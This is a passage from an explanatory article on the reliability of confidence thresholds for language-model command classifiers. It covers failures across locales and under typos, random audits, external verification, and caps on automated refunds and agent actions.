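The margin above the target explains the failures. In English, Jev accepted more than 99% of commands, and 96.2% of those were right, so it could lose 1.2 points before missing the 95% target. It met the target in every locale where accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and missed it in all the others. Setting a new threshold in each locale helps, but it can make the model reject most commands. With thresholds set by Learn then Test, the released multilingual Laya met the target in 35 of the 51 locales,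 but in a typical locale it accepted only 45 of every 1,000 commands.

Typing errors can have a similar effect. When Brom added typos to about 10% of the words and removed accents, capitals and punctuation, Jev's accuracy on English commands fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. Thresholds set on clean text failed for Jev in nine of the twelve conditions with typing errors in English and Portuguese. In those nine, they missed the 95% target in 13% to 81% of the samples, whether Brom used Learn then Test or the Bayesian rule.

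He also searched for the most damaging typo in each command. A single typo changed the further trained Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands. The decisions that the search changed, some of which took several typos, had a median confidence of 0.9999 before the typos were added. In English, spelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather query to playing music.

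These results come mostly from one dataset of short commands, and the typos are artificial. Other tasks may leave more or less margin. But the basic problem is general, since no test on clean English text can guarantee accuracy on other text. A company can reduce the risk by setting its threshold on graded examples of the messages it receives, including their mistakes. Training on noisy text also raised Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands by 1.6 points, with no measurable loss on clean ones.

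### Safeguards that don't depend on the score

A company that reviews only low-scoring answers never sees the errors in the answers it accepts. It can estimate how common those errors are by having people check a random sample of the accepted answers. The sample has to be random because low-scoring answers usually come from harder questions, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the rate among accepted answers. Alves and Vermeersch also recommend reviewing some high-confidence answers to notice changes and to collect data for retraining.

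Brom simulated this with streams of 9,000 commands that changed partway through. In one kind of stream, new types of command appeared, and in another, the correct labels for some commands were swapped. People labelled every withheld command and a random 5% of the accepted ones. Brom measured accuracy after the change in blocks of 500 commands. If nobody adjusted the model or the threshold, accuracy fell below the 95% target in 94% to 96% of these blocks. Running Learn then Test again in every block reduced this to 37% with new types of command and 21% with swapped labels. However, people then had to label many more commands, 302 of every 1,000 with new types of command and 572 with swapped labels.

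Small audits are slow to detect problems. If 5% of 500 accepted answers are audited, 25 answers are graded. When accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the expected number of errors in those 25 rises only from 1.25 to 2.5, and an increase that small could easily be due to chance. In Brom's simulation, a system that used audits to decide when to retrain typically started retraining about 1,900 to 2,800 commands after the change. Audits also find most errors only after the software has acted on them.

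*External verification* can stop a wrong action before it happens. Software can run tests on code that a model wrote, recalculate a sum, or look up an order before issuing a refund. Suppose a check stops 80% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Of the 35 errors among B's 700 accepted answers, 7 would get through, and with a loss of 9 per error, the total would rise from 350 to 602.

The check has to add information that the model's confidence doesn't already contain, as retrieved facts did for the judging models Feng and colleagues tested. Even with the source text, GPT-6 Luna was often wrong about whether a response agreed with it. A program that compares an order number with a database has a narrower task and is easier to test.

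A company can also limit the damage one action can do. Suppose a correct automatic refund saves €1 of staff time and a wrong one loses the amount refunded. The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.95 for a €19 refund, 0.99 for €99 and 0.999 for €999. Confirming such low error rates takes thousands of graded answers, so it is much easier to let the software issue only small refunds and have a person approve the rest. Making actions reversible also lowers the loss from a mistake. If the loss falls from 9 to 3, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and B's total rises from 350 to 560.

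Such limits matter even more for *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out a series of actions. If each action has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a task of 20 actions has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake. A threshold tested on single answers doesn't guarantee anything about the whole task. Alves and Vermeersch describe earlier work that used conformal prediction to make an agent ask for help when more than one action remained plausible. This can stop an agent before a doubtful step, but not before a mistake made with high confidence. A cap on spending or actions per hour still limits the losses that build up from such mistakes before an audit finds the problem.
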